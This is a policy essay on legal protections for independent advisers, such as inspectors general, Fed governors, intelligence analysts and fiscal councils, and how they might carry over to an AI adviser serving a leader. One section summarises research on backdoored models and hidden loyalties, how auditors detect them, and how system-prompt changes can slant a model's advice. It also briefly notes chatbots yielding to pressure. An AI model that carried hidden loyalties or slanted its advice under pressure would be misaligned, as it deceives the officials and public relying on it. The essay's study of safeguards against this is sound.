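Congress put inspectors general into twelve federal agencies with the Inspector General Act of 1978, and most of the government now has them. Each looks for waste, fraud and abuse in its own agency. For the larger agencies, the president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and the Act requires that they be chosen for integrity and professional ability, without regard to party. The agency head has general supervision over the inspector general but cannot stop an audit or investigation, except in some security matters, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The head must also pass the inspector general's regular reports to Congress and may add comments but not change the text.

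The Act was much weaker on dismissal. It allowed the president to remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress the reason. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981 and later reappointed some. Congress began requiring 30 days' notice in 2008. After Donald Trump removed or replaced several inspectors general in 2020 with little explanation, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring detailed reasons specific to each case. The law also made it harder for a president to replace a dismissed inspector general with an ally, by generally limiting temporary appointments to people already working in an inspector general's office.

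On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect, citing "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She found that reinstatement would not prevent irreparable harm, because Trump could dismiss them again after sending Congress a proper notice and waiting 30 days.

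The rule required only a month's delay and an explanation, so even a court that enforced it in full could have given the inspectors general little more. But the same rule might do more for an AI adviser. The dismissals were widely known within hours, whereas a change to a system prompt can go unnoticed for years unless notice is compulsory. The change would also be easier to reverse. A judge may hesitate to make a president work with an inspector general he has fired, but an engineer can restore last month's configuration in an afternoon without humiliating anyone. A good law would make this automatic, so that any change made without notice would lapse and the previous configuration would return until the 30-day notice period had run.

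A leader can also weaken an auditor by cutting off money, which protection from dismissal does not prevent. In October 2025 the Office of Management and Budget withheld funding from the council that supports inspectors general, and several of their websites went offline.

### What the Supreme Court now allows

Two decisions of 29 June 2026 limit how far Congress can protect any office inside the US executive. In one of them, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such restrictions since 1935. They reasoned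 that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. The same reasoning is the main democratic objection to protecting an adviser. The protections of dozens of similar agencies now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Fed is the exception, at least for now. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices kept her in office while she fights the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), they decided that courts may review whether the president really had cause.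 The cause must be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A governor must also receive notice and a chance to answer, perhaps only in writing, before she is removed. The majority justified treating the Fed differently on the grounds that it resembles the national banks of the early republic. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

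The majority did not decide whether the allegations would justify dismissal, and Trump has tried again. In August 2026 the White House told Cook that he was considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*). In October he set up a committee to question her at a hearing, now due in December (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its members are his chief economic adviser and two other people he chose for senior posts. Cook's lawyer has refused to take part and, in a letter, calls the committee a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). A president can meet a procedural requirement with a procedure he controls, but Cook has a second protection that the inspectors general lacked, because a court can still review whether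 the committee's reasons amount to cause.

Congress could arguably protect the people who run an AI adviser from dismissal. The Court left open whether every office that Congress creates has executive power, and the powers that counted against the Federal Trade Commission were making binding rules, judging cases and suing people. An office that only forecasts harvests does none of these. But the majority also wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with, and an adviser in the White House seems as clear a case of this as any. The protection would probably have a better chance of being upheld if the office served Congress as well as the president. The Congressional Research Service points out that the rules for more junior officials, which would matter for the adviser's engineers, are also unsettled.

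Congress has other tools that don't depend on job security. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work, and suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. For an AI adviser, such a rule might require four votes on a five-member board, including at least one from the opposition, for any change to the configuration. The president could still dismiss the members, but a board without a quorum couldn't approve anything, so the old configuration would stay in place. The rule would also delay changes, which is serious if the model has a security hole. The board could allow emergency repairs that lapse after, say, two weeks unless it approves them.

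### What it means to dismiss a machine

A leader can get rid of an AI adviser by retraining it, replacing it, cutting its funding or no longer asking it anything. Each of the devices that protect a person would have to take a different form:

| Device | Version for an AI adviser | What the leader could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by more than one body | A second body approves the configuration and the head of the office that runs it | Fill both bodies with allies |
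| Fixed term | The approved configuration stays in force until a scheduled review | Block updates until the adviser is out of date |
| Removal only for cause | Changes need a listed reason, notice and test results from before and after | Describe a political change as a repair |
| Separate budget | Several years' money for computing, data and staff | Cut off the government data it needs |
| Narrow mandate | A list of subjects on which it must report, and no power to decide | Send awkward questions to another system |

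"Cause" is the hardest of these to apply to an AI model. Misconduct by a governor is rare, but models are routinely changed for innocent reasons, and if each change needed a hearing, the office would either stop updating the model or approve everything. A workable law would sort changes by their effect on the model's answers. The office could put a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions, including some on subjects where the government has made promises, and send a change to full review only if the answers shift noticeably. Somebody outside the leader's control would have to choose the questions and keep some of them secret, or the leader's staff could tune the model to pass.

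The law must also protect the staff. In the wheat example, one administrator could add the misleading instruction. A leader who cannot legally change the configuration may still be able to dismiss an administrator who refuses to add it and appoint one who will. Requiring two people to approve each change helps if they report to different superiors. If each has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to pressure, and their choices are independent, the chance that both give in is 9 per cent. If the leader can dismiss both, that chance will be closer to 30 per cent. One of the two should therefore work for the legislature or the courts, and both need the right to refuse an unlawful change without losing their jobs.

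A law cannot make a leader listen, but it can require the adviser to produce its harvest forecast on a fixed date and send it to every minister. The leader could ignore the forecast but could not prevent it by not asking for it. He could also set up a second, obedient system and take its advice instead, just as presidents have often preferred friends to official advisers. The ministers would then at least have two forecasts to compare.

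### An evaluator that answers to Congress

All of these rules assume that someone can tell whether an adviser favours the leader. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes what an examiner would look for. It separates sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can be a general political slant, which ordinary tests catch fairly easily. It can also be a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that only a particular phrase or condition triggers, or a hidden loyalty, which needs no such trigger. When IAPS wrote the report, it thought models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated hidden loyalties but might be soon.

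IAPS recommends securing the computers on which developers build and run models, tracing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use in case the other defences have failed. It would give most of the work to the executive branch. Intelligence agencies would test developers' security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary standards, the Department of Homeland Security would host a centre for sharing warnings, and research agencies such as DARPA would pay for better methods.

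The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* builds on that report but objects to leaving all the testing to the executive. Executive agencies have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but not for one that favours the president. The executive also has great leverage over the companies that build the models. It buys from them (the Pentagon signed agreements with four companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million), licenses exports of the chips they need, enforces competition law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to use. A company may therefore adjust its model to suit the administration without being asked. The paper adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model could also be used to shape it.

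It proposes an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both government models and the commercial ones that most offices use. It would try to provoke disloyal behaviour, report the results to Congress and publish them where possible. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks companies might welcome this, because a developer under pressure to insert a hidden loyalty could truthfully answer that the evaluator would find it.

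That answer would be true only if the evaluator had enough access. In one exercise the proposal cites, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors today can also only question the model. Private researchers could begin testing commercial models at once, as the Foundation for American Innovation urges, but finding nothing through questions alone would be weak evidence that a model had no well-hidden loyalty.

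GAO has the right kind of independence for the job. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, after a congressional commission suggests candidates, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a single 15-year term. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, but Congress can, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A GAO evaluator could therefore report that the president's adviser was disloyal to the law but could not order anyone to switch it off.

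One of the better arguments for keeping evaluation in the executive is that an agency that finds a backdoor in a military system can stop using the system the same day. Executive evaluators also have security clearances, knowledge of foreign attacks and, in the National Security Agency, some of the government's best technical staff. Congress also has interests of its own, and might publicise every ambiguous test result if its majority is hostile to the president, or bury clear evidence of a problem if its majority is friendly. Giving Congress a copy of the model's weights would also create another place from which a spy could steal them.

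Most of these points concern attacks by outsiders, though, and none gives the executive a reason to investigate whether models are loyal to it. It makes more sense to divide the work. Executive agencies would test for sabotage, foreign backdoors and loyalty to developers, and the congressional evaluator would test for loyalty to the president and his officials. The evaluator should be able to examine models but not change them, because Congress could also use its access to shape them.

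A larger gap in the proposal is that it concentrates on models, though a new system prompt can slant the advice of even a perfectly loyal one. The evaluator would need to see the configuration that the White House actually uses, and GAO has failed to get much less than that. In 2002 the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, and GAO did not appeal. Congress could write a clearer right of access into law and refuse to fund the adviser without it, but it would have to do so before the president came to depend on the system, while a threat to withhold the money was still credible.

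## Legal duties to report honestly: intelligence assessment

A leader who cannot dismiss an adviser may still tell her what to write, so some laws protect the content of the advice as well as the adviser. The most detailed of these laws concern intelligence assessments, which are judgements, usually secret, about threats and events abroad. The analysts who write them are more like AI advisers than central bankers are, because they make no decisions and work for the leader who reads their assessments.

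### What the laws require

The U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* after intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and mistakenly assessed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Act created a director of national intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Section 1019 requires the director to assign someone to ensure that finished assessments are "timely, objective, independent of political considerations" and based on all available sources. That person regularly reviews assessments but may not help to write them. Section 1017 requires a process for "red-team analysis", in which analysts test a conclusion by arguing against it, though only "as appropriate". Section 1020 provides for an ombudsman, who can advise analysts and open inquiries into "real or perceived problems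 of analytic tradecraft or politicization".

Zulauf writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the wording of the Act probably gives too little guidance for daily work. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), provides the details. Analysts may not slant an assessment to promote a "particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". They must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Words for probability have fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Analysts who state their confidence in the evidence must do so in a separate sentence from the likelihood of the event, because readers confuse the two. Assessments must also report significant disagreements between agencies. Zulauf always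 wears a card printed with the standards, but wonders whether everyone pays attention to them.

The directive is the director's own order, so a director can rewrite it. The ombudsman holds no other post in ODNI and is supposed to work independently, but reports to one of the director's deputies. Neither the directive nor the three sections of the Act expressly forbid a president or director from ordering a particular conclusion.

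Australian law comes much closer to doing so. In the 1970s a royal commission under Justice Robert Hope recommended an independent agency to give the prime minister assessments, according to the Australian Government's explanatory memorandum to the current law. The Australian Government's *Office of National Intelligence Act* (2018) governs that agency's successor, the Office of National Intelligence. The prime minister may direct the office's director-general on how it does its work, but the director-general is not "subject to direction" on the content of an assessment or "any conclusions to be reached" in it. If the director-general asks for a direction in writing, the prime minister must provide it, and a copy must go to a separate watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The office may not dictate the conclusions of other agencies.

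This gives the director-general a right to refuse, but the Act sets no penalty for a prime minister who makes an improper request. The director-general can be dismissed only on listed grounds, such as misbehaviour, but each term lasts at most five years. A director-general who wants to be reappointed might neither refuse an improper request nor ask for it in writing. An AI adviser is even less likely to insist on a written record, so a law governing AI advisers should require one every time.

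### From the request to the reader

A US assessment usually begins with a question from the White House or a department, and the wording can favour one answer. For example, "How does the regime use this gang?" presupposes that it does. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, handles questions that concern several agencies. Its reports range from a single page on an urgent matter to studies that take months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

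The drafter decides which reports to believe, and may soften a conclusion she expects to be unwelcome, even if no one tells her to. The draft then goes to the other agencies, which can correct it or record a dissent. A senior official might pressure an agency to dissent or to withdraw a dissent.

During review, the leader's staff may ask for a second look. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* explains that such requests are normal and healthy unless they come with pressure for a certain result. The pressure can be open, such as an official editing the conclusion, or indirect, such as a joke about an analyst who missed something "obvious", a meeting she isn't invited to, or a hint that she might lose her job. After publication, officials still control who receives the assessment and when, and can replace it with a spoken summary.

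### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked the intelligence agencies to assess the links between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Council completed its assessment on 26 February and found that the government did not control the gang and was not directing its crimes in the United States.

On 15 March Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act against alleged members of the gang. The act allows a president to deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so Trump claimed that the Venezuelan government was behind the gang. The New York Times reported on 20 March that the agencies disagreed. The next day, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into the leak.

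On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to then director of national intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the Council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. By the end of the week he wanted a new one that reflected "basic common sense". He wrote that sending violent migrants to the United States was the act of a hostile nation, even if Venezuela's government was not specifically directing the gang. On 3 April, according to Savage, Barnes and Haberman of the New York Times, he wrote to a group of intelligence officials that "some rewriting" was needed "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

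The final memo, dated 7 April, kept the main conclusion that Venezuela's leaders "probably sometimes" tolerated the gang at home but probably had no policy of cooperating with it. The government later declassified the memo and released it in response to a freedom of information request. In mid-May Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the Council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* (2025).

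ODNI called Kent's request "common practice" and the New York Times' timeline "false and fabricated", in a statement that the newsletter writer Davis reproduced. It also accused Collins and Langan-Riekhof of politicising intelligence themselves. Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS analysis, finds that accusation extremely hard to believe. But she also says the first request may have been innocent. More than a month had passed, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had since interviewed detained migrants who linked Venezuelan officials to the gang. Kent may have wanted the analysts to take the interviews into account.

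That explanation fits the email of 24 March better than the one of 3 April, which gave the political interests of two officials as the reason for the rewriting. Even the first email mixed the question of whether mass migration counts as a hostile act, which is partly a matter of policy, with the factual question of whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. An elected government may take its own view on the policy question, but Kent's argument did not depend on the answer to the factual one.

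The rules for the written assessment worked fairly well. The memo explained, over half a page, how analysts had judged the interviews and why most agencies did not believe the detained migrants, who had reasons to accuse the government. It listed signs that would change the assessment, such as weapons transfers. It also recorded that the FBI agreed with the main finding but thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Harding notes that agencies tend to overvalue intelligence they collected themselves.

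The people who wrote the text had much less protection. Members of the Council serve at the director's pleasure, so Gabbard needed no cause to remove its leaders. The IC Analytic Ombudsman can investigate politicisation, but no finding on this case appears to have become public. The office did report on an earlier case, the analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election, in January 2021, two months after the vote. Zulauf, then the ombudsman, found that officials had altered analysis about Russia, but also that some analysts had held back on China because they disliked the administration's policies. So analysts can politicise an assessment too, as ODNI alleged in 2025.

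Congress changed the oversight rules in December 2025. Section 1019 now requires a yearly survey of analysts on objectivity, but no longer requires the director to brief Congress every year on the reviews of finished assessments, according to Counsel Stack's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. Until December 2027, the director must still send congressional committees a yearly report on complaints to the ombudsman, listing the products concerned. The committees should therefore know if anyone complained about the Venezuela memo, even if the public doesn't.

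In June 2025, Gabbard tightened her control over the Council's assessments, Axios reported. She left office a year later, and Trump made Bill Pulte acting director. Within days, Pulte removed about 50 ODNI staff, including a deputy director, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*. Jay Clayton took over in August 2026 and wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions, according to Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) relays an NBC News report that Clayton is asking some of the dismissed staff to return. The next director could dismiss them again, because the law protecting them has not changed.

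### The same duties for an AI adviser

The people who received Kent's emails could resist them. Two weeks later the conclusion remained, and somebody had given the emails to a newspaper. An AI adviser told to show "basic common sense" might produce the desired text in a minute. The chatbots in the UNESCO test often gave way under less pressure. A law for AI advisers would therefore have to place most of its duties on the people who run the system.

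The first duty would be to state confidence and evidence separately. In the wheat example, the adviser might report that the harvest will very likely fail and, in a separate sentence, that its confidence is low because ten of the forty districts have not reported. The leader could reasonably respond by sending inspectors to those districts. If the adviser merged the two sentences into "the harvest may fail", the leader would not learn how likely failure is or how to find out more.

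The duty to explain a changed judgement could be more useful for AI advisers than for human analysts, because staff can rerun the old version of an AI. Suppose the adviser estimates the chance of a failed harvest at 85 per cent in May and, after a model update, at 30 per cent in June. Staff run the old model on the June data, and it gives 80 per cent. New data therefore account for 5 points of the fall and the new model for 50. The update may have improved the estimate, but the office would still have to explain the change to ministers, who might otherwise attribute it to better weather.

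An AI adviser should also report minority findings. If two models forecast a failed harvest and a third does not, the leader should see the third forecast, its reasons and the data it used. A model given only the district reports will give them too much weight, as agencies do with their own intelligence. Three models trained on much the same text may also share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A leader may welcome a minority finding only because it supports what they already think. In the Venezuela case, the recorded dissent was closer to the president's position than the majority view was. An AI office could produce such a dissent by adding a model likely to support the leader's view, so the law should require the office to choose the panel before anyone asks the question.

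Delivering the same text to several people makes it harder to suppress or soften. In Australia, if the director-general and the board that considers national assessments cannot agree, everyone who receives the assessment must also receive a statement of the disagreement. The director-general must also keep the leader of the opposition informed on significant intelligence matters, but need not hand over every document. An AI adviser's full forecast could go to the leader, ministers, the opposition leader and the chair of a legislative committee at the same time.

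If five recipients each had a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a misleading public summary, and acted independently, there would be a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one objected. But ministers whom the leader appointed will often stay silent together, so adding one opposition leader may help more than adding four ministers. However, a leader who knows that his rivals will read the answers may stop asking awkward questions. A fixed schedule of forecasts would still cover the most important subjects, and he could keep exploratory questions private.

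Finally, the office should log every request to revise the advice, with the requester's name and the text before and after. Kent's requests came to light because he put them in emails. If he had made them by telephone, the analysts' testimony might have been the only evidence. The log must cover changes to the system prompt as well as requests to redo a single answer, since either can have the same effect.

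Someone outside the office should then review the results, just as section 1019 keeps the reviewer out of the drafting. If the reviewer checks a random 5 per cent of the adviser's reports, a single altered report has a 5 per cent chance of being checked, but if 20 reports are altered, the chance of checking at least one is 64 per cent. Random checks are better at finding repeated slanting than a single lie, so reports on subjects where the leader has made a public promise should always be reviewed.

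### An AI "Chief Skeptic"

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two instructors at the US Army's staff college, propose to build dissent into the AI adviser itself. Their "Chief Skeptic" would be an AI model designed mainly to raise doubts. It would use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. In the wheat example, the crop may be failing, or district officers may be exaggerating their losses to get aid. Low figures from the districts don't help decide between these explanations because they fit both, but satellite images of dry fields do because they fit only the first.

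The Chief Skeptic would also require numbers instead of vague words. Woolley and McConnell argue that such a system would have required a probability of catastrophic failure before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and that managers could hardly have defended the launch once they had that number. They also believe it would have dismantled the case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction by making policymakers consider that Saddam Hussein might be bluffing.

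But requiring a leader to hear dissent does not make him act on it. The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq recorded that the State Department's analysts did not see a convincing case that Saddam had restarted his nuclear weapons programme, and the United States still invaded. In the 1960s George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued repeatedly against escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, later wrote that officials made Ball their in-house devil's advocate, asked for his views from time to time, felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, and carried on. An AI adviser might be even easier to treat this way, since it cannot resign in protest.

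A skeptic that objects to everything also gives the leader no information. Suppose 20 of 100 plans would fail. If the system objects to all 100, a plan it objects to still has a 20 per cent risk of failure. If it objects to only 25, 16 of which would fail, a plan it objects to has a 64 per cent risk, and a plan it approves has a risk of about 5 per cent. To be useful, the system must sometimes approve, and someone has to keep track of whether its objections were right.

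The law could make dissent harder to ignore by requiring the leader to answer a serious objection in writing and send the answer to everyone who received the forecast. The leader could still decide not to import grain, but if the harvest failed, ministers and legislators would have the warning and his reason for rejecting it. Ball's colleagues did not have to provide such a record. The requirement would matter most to a leader who expects to face an election or an inquiry.

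### Secret advice has few defenders

Only people who have seen the original text can tell that someone has changed it. In the Venezuela case, the public learned of the February assessment from a leak and of the April one from a freedom of information request. Without those disclosures, only officials with security clearances would have known that the president's claim contradicted his own agencies' advice, and they had good reason to keep quiet. The Justice Department was looking for whoever had leaked the first assessment, and in early May Gabbard promised to "aggressively pursue" leaks she considered politically motivated, according to Just Security. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that intelligence staff are learning from dismissals and withdrawn security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

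Similarly, in Australia, a member of the Office of National Intelligence who discloses its work without permission can go to prison for ten years. The law exempts information given to the Inspector-General's staff for their official work, so an analyst under pressure can lawfully take the evidence to an outsider who has power to investigate. The staff of an AI adviser would need at least the same protection. It would also help if the law named a second lawful recipient, such as a legislative committee, in case the inspector favoured the leader.

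Giving people access to an assessment is not enough if they don't read it. Members of Congress could read the full 2002 estimate on Iraq, including its dissents, before they voted on the war. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The public version left out the dissents. People would be more likely to read a short forecast that puts its disagreements on the first page, and an AI adviser can produce one at almost no cost.

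Some secrecy is justified, because an assessment can reveal an informant or an intercepted telephone line. But the sources usually need more secrecy than the conclusion, and a government can often release the conclusion without the sources, as the United States eventually did with the Venezuela memo. A harvest forecast based on rain gauges and satellite images contains few such secrets. Releasing it early might raise grain prices before the government has bought any grain, which would justify a delay of some weeks, but not a rule that only the leader may see it. Under a ruler, even a long list of recipients may help little, because everyone on it could depend on him for their job or safety.

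## Independent forecasters and fiscal councils

Anyone can compare a published forecast with what happened, without needing a leak. If officials soften their forecasts year after year, most of the errors will be in the same direction. A leader can still get a comforting figure from his forecasters, but their reputation will suffer later. This check works only if the forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong and the forecasters care about their reputation.

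Governments have tried independent forecasting mostly with budgets. A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can forecast high tax revenue, and so put off raising taxes or cutting spending. Many countries have therefore set up a fiscal council, a public body that assesses or produces budget and economic forecasts independently of the government. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted 54 at the end of 2024.

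### How optimistic official forecasts are

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected better budgets and faster growth than they got:

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (percentage points) |
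|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Honest forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they go, but their errors should roughly cancel out. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Three years ahead, the American and British budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3 per cent of GDP. That was roughly the size of the actual deficits, which means both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

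Some of this bias may be unintentional. Many of the European figures cover only 2001 to 2009, a period that ended in a deep recession few forecasters of any kind expected. That recession probably accounts for part of the three-year error. A government may also miss an honest budget forecast because its ministries overspend.

The bias was larger in booms, especially in euro countries, which have agreed to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. For each percentage point that output rose above trend, their two-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5 per cent of GDP. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* found that most euro countries that broke the limit kept forecasting that they would soon be back under it. The rule gave them a reason to adjust the forecast instead of the budget. A law that forced the cabinet to import grain whenever its AI adviser forecast a failed harvest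 would likewise tempt the cabinet to adjust the forecast.

### Four ways to separate the forecast from the government

| Body | Who supplies the assumptions | Who must use the result | If the government disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Its own economists; another congressional staff estimates tax bills | Congress, when it applies its budget rules | The president publishes a rival forecast |
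| UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) | A committee of three, with detailed figures from ministries | The Treasury, for the annual Budget | The government must explain why to Parliament |
| Dutch CPB | Its own economists; the finance ministry forecasts revenue | The cabinet, by custom and under EU rules | Ministers can argue, but do not normally substitute their own figures |
| Chile's expert panels | Outside economists, for the copper price and trend growth only | The finance ministry, when it works out how much it may spend | It must change its budget target |

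Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the president's figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director, so a president can ignore a CBO forecast but cannot edit it. Congress can still skew the forecasts through the way it writes laws. Frankel describes politicians who gave tax cuts expiry dates while openly planning to extend them, which forced CBO to forecast only a small loss of revenue.

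In June 2025, when a set of tax cuts was about to expire, Senate Republicans changed the baseline for measuring their bill. CBO estimated that the bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with existing law. The chair of the Senate Budget Committee chose to compare it with a future in which the tax cuts never expired, and on that basis it reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. CBO published both figures. If last year's wheat harvest was as poor as this year's, a cabinet could do the same by comparing this year's harvest with last year's instead of with a normal year's. The reported loss would fall from 30 per cent to zero, even though the forecast had not changed.

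Under Britain's "comply or explain" arrangement, the government uses the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) as its own. It may disagree with them if it tells Parliament why, under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The OBR first forecasts the economy, then asks ministries to work out what the forecast means for each tax and type of spending, and questions the officials about their methods. The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee take full responsibility for the result, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). The Treasury may give the OBR guidance but may not prescribe its methods. In return, the OBR may not comment on the merits of a policy or consider alternatives to it.

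The CPB has much weaker legal protection because it is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs. But Dutch governments have used its forecasts for decades, and most large parties have asked it to cost their election programmes, so a cabinet that interfered would offend its allies as well as its opponents. Frankel cites research that found Dutch forecasts realistic, unlike those of other EU countries.

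Chile lets outside experts choose only two numbers, trend output and the long-run copper price, but a government would want to exaggerate these more than any others. Under a rule adopted in 2000, the government may run a larger deficit than its target only if output is below trend or copper is cheaper than its long-run price. If the government chose both numbers itself, it could call any boom permanent and spend the proceeds. The ministry drops the highest and lowest of the experts' estimates and averages the rest. Suppose six experts expect a copper price of $3.80, $3.90, $4.00, $4.10, $4.20 and $4.30 a pound, and a seventh, eager to please the minister, answers $8. The ordinary average would be $4.61, but Chile's method gives $4.10. An office that runs several AI models could combine their forecasts in the same way, so that tampering with one model would change little.

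Frankel credits these panels with Chile's lack of optimistic bias. Its official one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 per cent of GDP for the budget. But those averages start in 1977, 23 years before the panels existed, so they are weak evidence that the panels were responsible. In 2024 Chile missed its budget target by a wide margin, largely because the finance ministry had overestimated tax revenue, which neither panel forecasts.

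### Whether councils reduce the bias

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that countries with councils have more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts, but called their evidence tentative. Governments that don't mind being checked are more likely to create a council, and their forecasts might have been honest without one. A simple comparison of countries with and without councils can't separate the effect of the council from the effect of having such a government.

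In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) found that fiscal councils reduced forecast errors, within two years for growth and after four or five for revenue and spending. They compared 55 European and Latin American countries that created councils at different times, or not at all, between 1998 and 2019. For example, if the average error fell from 2.0 points to 1.2 in countries that created a council, and from 2.0 to 1.7 elsewhere over the same years, the council's estimated effect would be 0.5 of the 0.8-point improvement.

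This method removes lasting differences between countries, such as a finance ministry that was always careful, but not changes that arrive together with the council. A government elected to clean up the public finances may create a council and also stop inflating its forecasts, and it might have stopped even without a council. After the euro crisis, EU rules pushed even reluctant governments to set up councils, which makes selection less of a worry, but the same rules tightened budgets in other ways. The slow improvement in budget forecasts could reflect either a council gradually building a reputation or a finance ministry slowly reforming itself.

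Councils therefore probably help, at least where governments can tolerate them. There is much less reason to expect them to help under a ruler. Frankel could include only governments open enough to publish their forecasts. In *Fiscal Councils*, the economists Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun model a council that has no power over the budget and works by helping voters judge how good fiscal policy is. They show that it can restrain a well-intentioned government, but this restraint depends on voters, whom a ruler need not fear.

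An outside forecaster can also pick up the government's bias without being pressured. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) found that European Commission and OECD deficit forecasts for 15 European countries had some of the same problems as the governments' own forecasts. The agencies' staff lacked inside information, and they may have absorbed the governments' optimism while trying to glean that information from the governments' forecasts. An AI model that reads mainly official documents could easily absorb the government's bias in the same way.

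### Governments that avoided the forecast

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in 2008, with three members and a staff of analysts. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and the council criticised the new government's budget plans. By the end of that year parliament had cut most of the council's funding, and the council lost its staff. Its successor consists of the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair whom the country's president appoints. The constitution that took effect in 2012 gave this new council a veto over the budget, which fiscal councils almost never have. But it had no analysts to produce its own forecasts, and from 2013 one of its three members was György Matolcsy, who had been Orbán's economy minister before he became central bank governor. An AI adviser could similarly lose its engineers and computers even as its legal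 powers grew.

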